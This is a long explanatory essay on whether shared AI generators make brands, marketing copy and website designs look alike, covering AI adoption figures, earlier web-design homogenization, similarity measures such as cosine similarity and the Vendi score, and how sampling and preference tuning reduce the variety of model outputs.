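# Do shared AI generators make brands, marketing copy and design look alike?

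## Brand style, shared AI tools and the sameness that came before them

Companies increasingly use AI models to write advertising copy, draw pictures and build websites, and many use the same few models. Designers, marketers and researchers have therefore asked whether unrelated brands are coming to look and sound alike. The usual name for this is homogenization, which means a fall in variety across a whole set of works, regardless of the quality of each one. The worry is older than AI, since people had made the same complaint about logos, cafés and websites before 2020. That history matters for judging what AI has added.

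In *The web is losing its personality* (2026), the design engineer Ahmad Shadeed asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the front page of an invented financial company called Ledgerly. Claude returned a tidy page with a pill-shaped announcement above a large headline, two buttons below it and a row of three impressive statistics. Shadeed then changed the words and colours, and the same layout worked just as well for a coffee roaster and a dry cleaner. Once he blurred the page, nothing in it showed what kind of business it was for. Because Shadeed made the changes himself, the example illustrates how little the layout depends on the client, but it doesn't establish that three real clients, asking separately, would each have received that page.

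In *The sameness trap*, the consultancy EY describes workshops that were closer to a trial. Senior executives had 45 minutes to invent a snack with AI, including its name, packaging, marketing plan and jingle. The early sessions went very well, but after hundreds of them on several continents, the organisers noticed that teams who had never met kept inventing much the same product, each believing its idea was new. The snacks contained matcha, monk fruit and adaptogenic herbs (plants sold as a remedy for stress), and came in green and brown packets with minimalist lettering.

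This is an anecdote from EY, a consultancy that sells advice on the problem. EY doesn't say how many teams proposed matcha or which AI tools they used, and it had no group of executives do the exercise without AI. People in a hurry might well have come up with matcha using pen and paper. But the story illustrates why homogenization is hard to notice, since only the organisers, who saw all the sessions, could see the repetition.

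### What a shared generator changes

A brand's look consists of its colours, typefaces, layouts and kind of photography, and its voice is the way it words things. Together they give a firm brand distinctiveness, which means that buyers easily recognise it and can tell it from its rivals. Nichols, in *The Identity Crisis* (2026), an article for the British advertising industry's professional body, describes the goal as being recognisable "at 50 paces without a logo in sight". An advertisement that could belong to any of five competitors partly promotes the other four. But firms don't want to be different in every respect. Green packaging helps shoppers identify a health snack, for example, and the trade calls such conventions category codes. How much a firm gains by being different depends on what its competitors do.

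A generator is an AI model, or a product built on one, that produces text, images or code from a request. Requests leave nearly everything open. A request for "a launch page for a coffee roaster", for example, doesn't specify the typeface, the spacing, the number of buttons or the rhythm of the headline, so the generator has to choose them. A default is a choice the generator makes because the user left it open. Human designers also fill gaps out of habit and training, but their habits differ from one designer to the next, whereas clients who use the same generator may all get variations on a single set. A generator has a house style when its defaults give work for unrelated clients a recognisable look or voice. Tyler Berry, who co-founded the creative company YeahNice, told Nichols that AI-generated work often looks as if one studio had made all of it. A house style can help an agency stand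 out from other agencies, but it is much less useful to clients who compete with each other.

Users can override defaults, and several of the agency people Nichols interviewed attribute the whole problem to users who don't. Brandon Kaplan of McCann New York blames the habit of accepting a model's first answer. Chris McKibben of Dentsu Creative goes further and suggests that a well-trained model with robust brand guidelines might help make brands more distinctive. They may be right, but agencies sell human judgement, so they have an interest in concluding that it is what counts.

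A shared generator can improve individual works while making the whole set less varied. Suppose ten small shops have built their own websites. Two are handsome, eight are clumsy, and no two are alike. All ten then switch to the same generator and receive the same good page. Eight owners now have a better website than before, but there is one design where there used to be ten. Economists describe a similar effect of trade. In a passage that MetaFilter's *AirSpace* (2016) reproduces, Alex Tabarrok explains that when regions start to trade, production concentrates on fewer varieties, so the number of varieties in the world falls even as each consumer gets more to choose from.

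Rating works one at a time, however carefully, therefore cannot detect homogenization. Detecting it requires comparing the works with each other, and researchers have several formulas for this.

### How many firms use generators

In official surveys, roughly a fifth to two-fifths of firms use some form of AI. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees used it in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of firms of that size used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. The share was lower in the US, where *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more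 weight.

Much of that use does not involve copy or images. In an ONS survey of British firms, 18% said they used large language models, which write text, and 16% said they used AI to create visual content. In Latvia, 11.8% of firms used AI to generate images, video or sound in 2026, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). Across the European Union in 2025, 9.5% of firms used it to generate pictures, video or audio and 8.8% to generate written or spoken language, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Marketing is a narrower category, and Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) found that 5.4% of firms used AI for marketing or sales in 2025.

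Generative AI is much more widely used in advertising than in the general economy. The trade group IAB reported in *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026) that nearly two in three buyers of digital video advertising now use generative AI to make it, up from half in 2025. Those buyers expected a third of their ad assets to involve the technology in 2026 and 43% by 2027. These shares can include assets made only partly with AI.

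All these numbers depend on who answers the question. The ONS cites surveys of senior executives in which 71% of UK firms and 78% of US firms use AI, about double the official British rate and far above the official American one. Its own survey of individuals found that 55% of employed people use AI for work or education. Employers' answers may miss copywriters who use chatbots on their own initiative, so the official rates probably understate how much copy is written with AI. But they may overstate how much firms depend on AI, since only 10% of the British firms that use it describe their use as extensive. The largest gap is in data on websites, because the ONS list of technologies has no category for them and so doesn't show how many business sites AI generators built.

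If about one British firm in six makes visuals with AI, most of the country's commercial imagery is still made without it, so generators can't yet be the main reason for any sameness across the whole economy. Their effect should appear first where they are used most, such as in online advertising.

### Logos and cafés

People in branding already had a word for sameness before generators arrived. "Blanding" is the drift of company logos from stylised, individual marks toward bold, geometric sans-serif lettering, which lacks the small finishing strokes of traditional type. The Fashion Law's *Remember Blanding?* describes this change and a similar one in websites, which came to share large photographs under superimposed text and three-line "hamburger" menus. The frozen-food company Daily Harvest even sued a competitor over such a resemblance. Miles Marshall of the design agency Turner Duckworth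 told Nichols in 2026 that "brands were starting to look alike long before AI came along," and recalled the wave of near-identical brands that sold directly to consumers online. These observations from people who work with logos are plausible, but they include no count of logos or rate of change.

In 2016 the journalist Kyle Chayka described a similar sameness in interiors. His essay in The Verge, "Welcome to AirSpace", is about the coffee shops, bars, shared offices and rented flats that digital technology had helped to make look alike in every city, with reclaimed wood, Edison bulbs, industrial lighting and minimalist furniture. In a Guardian article of the same year, preserved at News Sniffer, he traced the style from Bangkok to Beijing and from Seoul to San Francisco. No company had imposed it. Chayka argued that people everywhere were absorbing the same images of what a good place looks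 like through Foursquare, Facebook, Instagram and Airbnb, which had taken over the role that television played in the previous century. His book *Filterworld* (2024) extends the argument to recommendation algorithms and to food and music.

Two objections to the essay apply to AI almost unchanged. Marginal Revolution's *Whiners, in this case whiners about Airspace* (2018) suggests that people stuck in AirSpace have mostly themselves to blame. A traveller who picks cafés from an app sees the ones the app favours, which are a poor sample of the city. People who feel that all advertising now looks AI-made may be relying on a similarly poor sample. The second objection comes from Haldar, who argues in notes on the essay that the look is much older than Airbnb or Foursquare and reflects how Western multinationals want to be seen. If so, the platforms spread a style that already had other causes.

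### Websites from 2003 to 2019

In *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* (2021), Goree, Crandall and colleagues tested the complaint that all websites look the same. They rendered 227,802 images of historical web pages from the Internet Archive, covering 10,482 websites. The sites came from three lists: the large American companies in the Russell 1000 stock index, the most-visited sites in Alexa's rankings, and nominees for the Webby design awards. For the closest analysis, they took 100 of the corporate sites with an archived copy every 15 days and compared every pair at each date, making about two million comparisons.

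No accepted measure of visual similarity existed, so they used three. For colour, they calculated how much one page's mix of colours would have to change to match another's, counting a shift to a neighbouring shade as a small change. For layout, they split each page into nested boxes along its gaps and borders, then calculated how much area they would have to insert, delete or relabel to turn one arrangement into the other. For the third measure, they trained a neural network to recognise which of the 100 companies a page belonged to. The network gives each page 100 scores, one per company, and they counted pages with similar scores as similar.

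The corporate sites grew more varied between 2003 and 2007, then more alike. The average distance between layouts fell 44% from 2010 to 2019, the colour distance fell 32% from 2008 to 2019, and the distance measured by the neural network fell 30% from 2007 to 2019. Layouts also converged in the other two samples, the most-visited sites and the award nominees. Colours converged only among the corporate sites. They became more varied among the most-visited sites and stayed roughly level among the nominees.

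The researchers thought the most likely cause was shared code. Web designers rely on libraries and frameworks, which are packages of ready-made code for things like menus, columns and buttons. The designers' own code became less similar over the period, but the libraries they used overlapped more, and that overlap correlated closely with visual similarity (0.77). Two trends that rise in the same decade will often correlate whatever the cause, so comparing individual pairs of sites is more informative. Pairs that both used Bootstrap, a framework from Twitter, tended to have more similar layouts, while pairs that shared SWFObject, a tool for embedding Flash animations, tended to have less similar ones. Sharing a tool is apparently not enough to make two sites alike, and it seems to matter whether the tool comes with a look of its own. However, only 287 of the 65,703 pairs shared Bootstrap,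 so the evidence on it is thin in that respect.

Mobile phones were the other possible cause. The turning point coincides with the first iPhone in 2007, after which pages had to adapt to small screens. Frameworks do this automatically, whereas doing it by hand is tedious. In 2015 Google began to favour mobile-friendly pages in its search results, which added commercial pressure. Goree and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between mobile support and visual similarity from month to month, but again, two trends that both rise over time will correlate even if neither causes the other. Their interviews with 11 veteran web designers are more informative, partly because the interviewers avoided asking about homogenization directly. Three designers named mobile browsers as a major reason for turning to layouts that adapt to the screen. One recalled an influx of software engineers around 2012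 to 2014 who relied on framework defaults because they had little design experience. Others described redesigns that became long negotiations with marketing departments and committees, where unusual colours were rarely kept.

Sameness also had benefits, since familiar layouts are easier to use and frameworks often include code that makes pages accessible to disabled visitors. The researchers did not judge whether the trend was good or bad. In a shorter account for general readers, however, Doosti, Crandall and colleagues (2020) raised the concern that the large technology companies that maintain popular libraries may gain outsized power over how the web looks. The same concern now applies to the companies that train generators.

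### What a claim about AI needs to be compared with

Corporate web layouts lost more than two-fifths of their measured variety in a decade when businesses could not yet use language models to create home pages. Finding that websites were more alike in 2026 than in 2019 would therefore provide very little evidence about AI, because the older trend might have continued. Any claim about AI's effect needs a comparison baseline, which is the similarity expected without the effect being tested.

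The web study can't serve directly as that baseline. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of websites that people made by describing them to an AI tool, cites it only as historical context because the two studies differ in their choice of sites, period, rendering method and measure of similarity. The web study also covers mostly American, English-language sites and stops in 2019, so it misses the years just before generators became common.

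In academic writing, a missing baseline can make an earlier change look like an effect of AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction, and tracks the share of four-word sequences that occur in at least two papers. That share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020 and was higher in every year from 2021 to 2025, reaching 0.45%. The rise began three conferences before any author could have used AI tools, and the share fell back to 0.39% in 2026, when use should have been heaviest. Comparing only 2020 with 2025 would hide both facts and make it look as though AI had begun to standardise the prose. A printed permission notice also appeared in 20 of the 25 papers drawn from 2020 but in only 6% of the 2019 papers, so its stock phrases alone could have been mistaken for convergence.

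The cleanest baseline is work that people make without AI, to the same brief, at the same time and measured the same way. In commercial design, the baseline also depends on what the generator replaces. A café that would have hired a designer may end up with a more ordinary website. If the café would have used a popular template instead, its site would have resembled its neighbours' anyway, and a generator could conceivably make it more individual. An average over both cases could show no change.

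Generators also trained on a web that the frameworks had already made uniform. Marshall told Nichols that AI reproduces the industry's conventions because it trains on what exists, but changes the speed. Porter (2026) likewise says in *Everything looks the same. Now what?* that AI is speeding up the blanding trend. Testing whether AI sped things up requires a measured rate of change from before the generators arrived. Such a rate exists for website layouts up to 2019, but the accounts of logos and cafés don't include one.

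## How similarity between designs and texts is measured

Goree and colleagues had to build their own measures of visual similarity for their study of websites. Most later research on AI uses a more general procedure that works for slogans as well as websites. Researchers collect a set of works, turn each one into an embedding, compare every pair and summarise the results in one or two numbers. Each step involves choices that can change the answer.

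### Comparing two works

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image. A neural network produces it in such a way that similar items get similar lists, which often contain several hundred numbers. To compare two lists, a and b, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the first number in a times the first in b, plus the second times the second, and so on through the lists. The bottom is the length of a times the length of b. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose two slogans had embeddings of only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3). The products add up to 24 and each list has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A third slogan at (4, −3) would score 0 against the first. Doubling every number in a list doesn't change the score, because only the list's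 direction matters. The highest possible score is 1. Some researchers report the distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a high figure can mean that two items are alike in one paper and different in another.

### Summarising many pairs

Comparing every pair in a set of n works gives n(n − 1)/2 similarity scores, or 45 for ten websites. Researchers most often summarise these scores by their mean. Another summary, nearest-neighbour similarity, is the mean or median of the scores between each work and the one most like it. This is often more relevant to a business, because customers are more likely to confuse a brand with its closest lookalike than with the average brand.

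Two sets of works can have the same mean pairwise similarity but very different average nearest-neighbour similarity. Suppose one set of ten websites consists of five pairs of identical sites, with nothing in common between one pair and the next, while in another set of ten every site is slightly similar to every other, with a score of 0.11. The mean is 0.11 in both sets, but the average nearest-neighbour similarity is 1 in the first and 0.11 in the second. Nearest-neighbour scores also tend to rise as a set grows, because each added work is another chance of a close match, so they are best compared between sets of the same size.

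Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 summaries of this kind on three aspects of variety, which were the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how far apart the categories lay. For each aspect, they built sequences of five datasets in which it rose step by step while the others stayed fixed, then checked whether each summary put the datasets in the right order. Several alternatives did better than the mean over pairs on all three aspects, and Su and colleagues advise against using the mean at all. When the number of categories is the main concern, they recommend the average distance to the nearest neighbour, among other summaries. But no summary was sensitive to only one aspect, so a change in any of these figures doesn't by itself show what kind of variety has changed.

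Researchers can also sort the works into clusters of similar items and count the clusters. A plain count gives a style with sixty users the same weight as a style with two. The effective number corrects for this. It is the number of equally common types that would give the same variety as the set observed, and one way to calculate it is the inverse Simpson index:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

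Each p is the share of works in one style. Suppose four styles have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.42, so the effective number of styles is 1/0.42, or about 2.4. This means the market has as much variety as one with 2.4 equally popular styles. If each of the four styles had a quarter of the market, the effective number would be 4.

Knowing the largest share also helps, because very different markets can have nearly the same effective number. The effective number is exactly 2 when two styles are equally common, and very close to 2 when one style has 70% of the market and thirty others have 1% each. A firm looking for an unusual design would have far more precedents in the second market.

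### The Vendi score

The inverse Simpson index requires someone, or some algorithm, to decide where one style ends and the next begins. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed in *The Vendi Score*, avoids that decision. It starts from the full table of pairwise similarities, including a 1 for each work's similarity to itself. Dividing the table by the number of works and calculating its eigenvalues gives a set of numbers, λ, that are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. These shares take the place of the shares of each style:

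Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If two works have similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Their score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 2 if they are completely different. At a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75. Partial resemblance therefore lowers the score partially, and nobody has to decide whether the two works belong to the same style. The score is 5 for the ten websites in five identical pairs and about 9.6 for the ten that all share a little.

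Friedman and Dieng took the idea from ecology, where the same formula, applied to the shares of different species, gives an effective number of species. They prefer the Vendi score to average dissimilarity partly because the average becomes less sensitive as variety grows. When the number of equally common, entirely different types rises from eight to sixteen, the Vendi score doubles, while average dissimilarity rises only from about 0.88 to 0.94. The Vendi score does not measure quality, so ten unusable but unrelated web pages would get the maximum score. Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting a measure of quality alongside it.

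### What an embedding mixes together

All these summaries depend on the embedding, which can combine subject, format and style in one list of numbers. Two coffee roasters' home pages may score as very similar because both show coffee, while a roaster's and a dry cleaner's pages built from the same template may score lower.

Text similarity scores can depend more on wording than on small differences in meaning. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) compared short passages with two altered versions of each. One was a near-copy with a single wrong fact, such as a beryllium surface where the original had magnesium. The other kept the facts but changed the style, and was usually much longer. On average, the near-copies scored 0.99 for similarity to the original and the faithful rewrites scored 0.83. The test used only one small embedding model, and part of the gap comes from the rewrites' length,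 but the result shows how strongly shared wording can affect a score that many people take to measure meaning.

Embeddings can also miss features of a text that are obvious to readers. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of AI answers for similarity of meaning and of form. The embedding scores correlated moderately with the ratings of meaning (0.417), but their correlation with the ratings of form (0.140) was too weak to distinguish from chance. The use of lists was the best predictor of how similar people found the answers' form, but it barely affected the embedding score. One pair had an embedding score of 0.852, yet people rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5. The researchers had edited some pairs to vary their form while keeping the content, so such mismatches may be less common in ordinary answers.

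How much writing style matters in measuring similarity depends on the question. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, wanted to compare ideas, so they used creativity tests with simple, structured answers, such as a list of ten unrelated words. This kept the models' writing habits from affecting the comparison. In a study of brand voice, those habits are much of what needs measuring, and a general text embedding could miss that two brands organise their copy in the same way.

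Specialised embeddings help to some extent. In training, image networks commonly learn to treat two altered copies of a picture, for example one recoloured and one blurred, as the same, which teaches them to disregard some of what makes up a style. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) instead describes an embedding intended to capture style and disregard the subject. But the two are hard to separate. *SCFlow* (2025) reports that style and content overlap significantly in embeddings from CLIP, a widely used model that relates images to text. For text, *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) reports that even embeddings designed for style still contain a lot of information about content.

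### Why the numbers don't travel

A similarity of 0.49 does not mean that people would find two designs 49% alike. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved that in some simple models cosine similarity depends on technical choices made during training and can be arbitrary. They warn that more complex models may have the same problem. Two embedding models can also give very different figures for the same works. The average similarity of the student websites in *One Tool, One Taste?* is 0.23 with one model and 0.56 with another. A score is more informative if researchers have checked it against human judgement, as Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) did for interface designs in *Design Creativity Bench*. Without such a check, it is safest to compare scores only when they come from the same embedding model and from works prepared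 in the same way.

Cluster counts are even less stable. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) applied three clustering methods to the same 2,150 metaphors about time and got 42, 5 and 4 clusters. Their paper, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputes an influential claim that AI models converge on the same answers. Clustering methods have settings, such as the smallest group that counts as a cluster, and usually no single setting is correct.

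Effective numbers have the same weakness when they are based on clusters, and they also depend on the formula used. For the four styles with shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the inverse Simpson index is 2.4, but the formula ecologists use for species, which gives more weight to rare types, gives 3.0. The name "Vendi score" is also ambiguous, because *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores. For two works with a similarity of 0.5, the member of the family that corresponds to the inverse Simpson index gives 1.6, and the original gives 1.75.

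This makes it risky to compare one effective number with another. *One Tool, One Taste?* compares 21.6 effective types of business with 12.0 effective designs and concludes that the designs were much less varied than the businesses. The first figure is an inverse Simpson index over labelled categories, which treats any two categories as entirely different, however similar they are. The second is a Vendi score, which falls when designs even partly resemble each other. Some of the gap could come from using different measures.

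### The comparison baseline

Even a well-chosen similarity score can mislead if it is compared with a weak baseline. Suppose researchers ask several AI models for a coffee roaster's slogan, and the slogans have an average similarity of 0.75. Answers to unrelated requests, such as a slogan and a refund policy, score 0.11. Almost any competent writers would produce a similarly large gap, because slogans for a coffee roaster are all short, sound like advertising and probably mention coffee.

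A better test is to give thirty copywriters the same brief. If their slogans have an average similarity of 0.60, the AI slogans are less varied than human ones. If the average is 0.76, the brief alone is enough to explain how similar the AI slogans are.

The slogans are invented, but the figure for unrelated requests is realistic. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between AI answers to different requests. The median was 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, though a comparison with unrelated requests would attribute it to the models. The stricter, same-request baseline still consists of AI answers, so it includes any writing habits the models share, and measuring how much those habits add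 requires human answers.

Good human baselines have become hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but didn't use the results, because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. Wenger and Kenett screened their 102 online participants for signs of automation. They also used answers that other researchers had collected in person before language models became widespread around 2022. Those answers were public, though, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

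### Three claims that need different evidence

People who write about homogenization often switch between three claims without noticing. The easiest to establish is that AI works resemble each other. Showing this requires only a set of AI works and a baseline for comparison, and human works made to the same brief may resemble each other just as much.

A stronger claim is that AI works resemble each other more than human works do. A test of this claim has to compare the similarity within a set of AI works with the similarity within a set of human works. Wenger and Kenett gave people and models the same creativity tests and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. For one of their measures, Rusia and colleagues instead compare AI works directly with human ones, which shows how different the two groups are but not how varied the human works are.

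The claim that matters most for brands is that the market as a whole has become less varied, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose AI works have an average similarity of 0.70 with each other, human works have 0.50 with each other, and an AI work and a human work have 0.45. If AI makes one work in six, the mean over all pairs in a large market is:

(1/6)² × 0.70 + (5/6)² × 0.50 + 2 × (1/6) × (5/6) × 0.45 ≈ 0.49

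That is slightly lower than the 0.50 of an all-human market, even though the AI works are much more alike than the human ones. The generators' common style is new to this market, so at first it adds variety. If AI makes nine works in ten, the mean rises to 0.65. The outcome also depends on how closely AI works resemble human ones. If that similarity were 0.55 instead of 0.45, the mean would be 0.52 when AI made one work in six, so the market would already be less varied than an all-human one.

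## Why one model keeps returning to the same answer

Two coffee roasters can separately give the same AI model the same request and receive almost the same slogan. This is within-model repetition, or similarity among one model's answers to the same or related requests. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with five separate requests for a joke about coffee. All five produced the same pun, about coffee that went to the police because it had been mugged. Models pick their words partly at random, so it isn't obvious why this happens.

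### How a model writes a slogan

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and the text so far. The program running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This random drawing is called sampling.

The probability of a whole slogan is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a slogan has five tokens and each has a probability of 0.8, the model will write exactly that slogan about 33% of the time. Fairly high probabilities at each step are therefore enough to make a model repeat one slogan often.

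Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less even. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. Close to 0, the program picks the most likely token almost every time. Temperatures above 1 narrow the gaps, so unlikely tokens come up more often.

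Raising the temperature makes unusual words more likely, but most of them are wrong. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, ten words that would fit the next place in a slogan share 99% of the probability equally, while a thousand unsuitable words share the other 1%. Raising the temperature to 2 gives the unsuitable words about half of the probability. Each is still much less likely than any word that fits, but there are a hundred times as many of them. A bad word also harms the text that follows, because the model has to continue from it.

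Programs can reduce the damage by discarding the least likely words before each draw, but this doesn't remove the repetition. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) raised the temperature to 2 and discarded every word less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, but most answers to the same request were still very similar. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on poems by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Higher settings generally made the poems more varied and worse.

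### What post-training maximises

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, which comes next, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer.

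One common method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score, or reward. They then train the language model to earn high rewards. An answer can score well without being any good, since the reward model makes mistakes, so developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

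maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. If p(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and r(y) is the reward for that answer, then:

new probability of y ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

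The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose two slogans start out equally likely and one receives 0.1 more reward. With β at 0.1, the higher-reward slogan becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β at 0.05 it becomes 7.4 times as likely. A weak penalty turns a slight preference into a large difference in how often each slogan appears.

If two slogans receive the same reward, however, the formula does not change how often one appears relative to the other. In theory, then, preference tuning should remove bad slogans and preserve the variety among equally good ones.

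### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues argue that this fails because raters don't reward quality alone. Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they have met them before and find them easy to take in. Typicality bias is the resulting tendency of raters to prefer familiar wording when quality is otherwise equal. To model it, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into the answer's true merit and a bonus for familiarity:

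r(y) = merit(y) + α × log p(y)

Here the base model's own probability stands in for familiarity, since a base model gives high probability to text that resembles what people usually write. The number α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives:

new probability of y ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(merit(y)/β)

Any positive α raises the original probabilities to a power above 1. The last factor is the same for answers of equal merit, so it cancels out, leaving only the original probabilities raised to that power.

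Suppose a base model would write three equally good slogans, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two firms that ask separately have a 38% chance of receiving the same slogan (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If α equals β, the power is 2, and the squared probabilities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the second row of the table. If α is twice β, the power is 3.

| Power | Slogan A | Slogan B | Slogan C | Chance that two firms get the same slogan | Effective number of slogans |
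|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 38% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 64% | 1.6 |

When raters think two slogans are equally good, a slight preference for the familiar one breaks the tie, and training amplifies that preference. Slogan A therefore gains even though nobody thinks it is better, and no rater has to dislike slogan C. Such ties are common among slogans but rare among answers to arithmetic problems, so the bias should matter most in creative work.

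A temperature of 0.5 also squares probabilities, but it does so for single tokens, while here the squaring applies to whole slogans. A user can't simply undo this by raising the temperature, because that would weaken the model's preference for good slogans as well as familiar ones and make unsuitable words more likely.

### Measuring the bias

Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters have this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5. When the gap in probability moved from one standard deviation against an answer to one standard deviation in its favour, the answer's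 predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

This is good evidence that raters choose more probable answers more often, but weaker evidence that they do so because those answers are familiar. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear answer may be both more probable and more helpful. The raters were also judging general answers, not advertising copy.

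In a second check, Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four preference datasets and measured how often five base models gave the higher probability to the answer that raters had chosen. The models did so between 52% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This check has the same weakness as the first, but to a greater degree, because the pairs weren't matched for correctness and AI models had supplied ratings in some of the datasets.

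The estimates of α don't give the power for any real model either, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The power also depends on β. The powers of 2 and 3 in the slogan example are only illustrations.

### Models before and after post-training

Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. The mode is the most common value in a set. The term was already used for generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that the problem is well documented in those networks.

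In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made an early systematic study of how training affects the variety of a language model's answers. They used versions of LLaMA 7B, a small model by later standards, that summarised Reddit posts or followed instructions. They collected 16 answers from each version to each of 500 inputs and compared the answers' wording, meaning and logical consistency. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made answers to the same input substantially less varied than instruction tuning alone did. On some measures, even answers to different inputs became more alike, as they would if the model had developed a house style. But RLHF also helped the models cope with unfamiliar inputs, so developers had a reason to accept the loss of variety. Because the comparison starts from instruction-tuned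 models, it doesn't show how much variety instruction tuning had already removed.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) did compare base models with post-trained ones, using two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions of each. The simplest test asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly. The post-trained models deviated from an even spread about ten times as much or more, mainly because they kept answering 7. Meta's own post-trained version gave that number most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. The formula predicts this pattern, because raising probabilities to a power makes the most likely answer even more likely.

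They also had people judge four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, raters compared 15 poems, five from the base model and five from each of two post-trained models, for a total of 720 comparisons. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. Raters' overall preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The study is small, with only four topics, but it suggests that training on overall preference favors pleasant writing over original writing. The result may suit a client who wants agreeable copy better than one who wants to stand out.

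Zhang and colleagues followed a 70-billion-parameter model called Tulu through its training. On their scale, where 100% means completely unrelated answers, variety fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference tuning. As a remedy, they propose asking the model for several answers together with their probabilities.

These comparisons show that post-training reduces variety, but none isolates typicality bias as the cause. The example answers or the training algorithm could also be responsible. In the random-number test, the version of Llama trained with instruction tuning alone, which uses no preference ratings, also favoured 7, though less than the others.

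### The case that repetition starts earlier

Peter West, who co-wrote the random-number study, has since helped argue for a different origin. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) propose in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn their favourite answers while learning to predict text, and that post-training only reveals and amplifies them.

Researchers studied two families of models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of post-training. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. After instruction tuning, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised it only modestly. Nearly the same requests drew the most repetitive answers at each stage. Preference ratings can't have directly caused repetition that was there before developers used them, but they may have contributed indirectly, because developers often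 take example answers from older models that have already had preference tuning.

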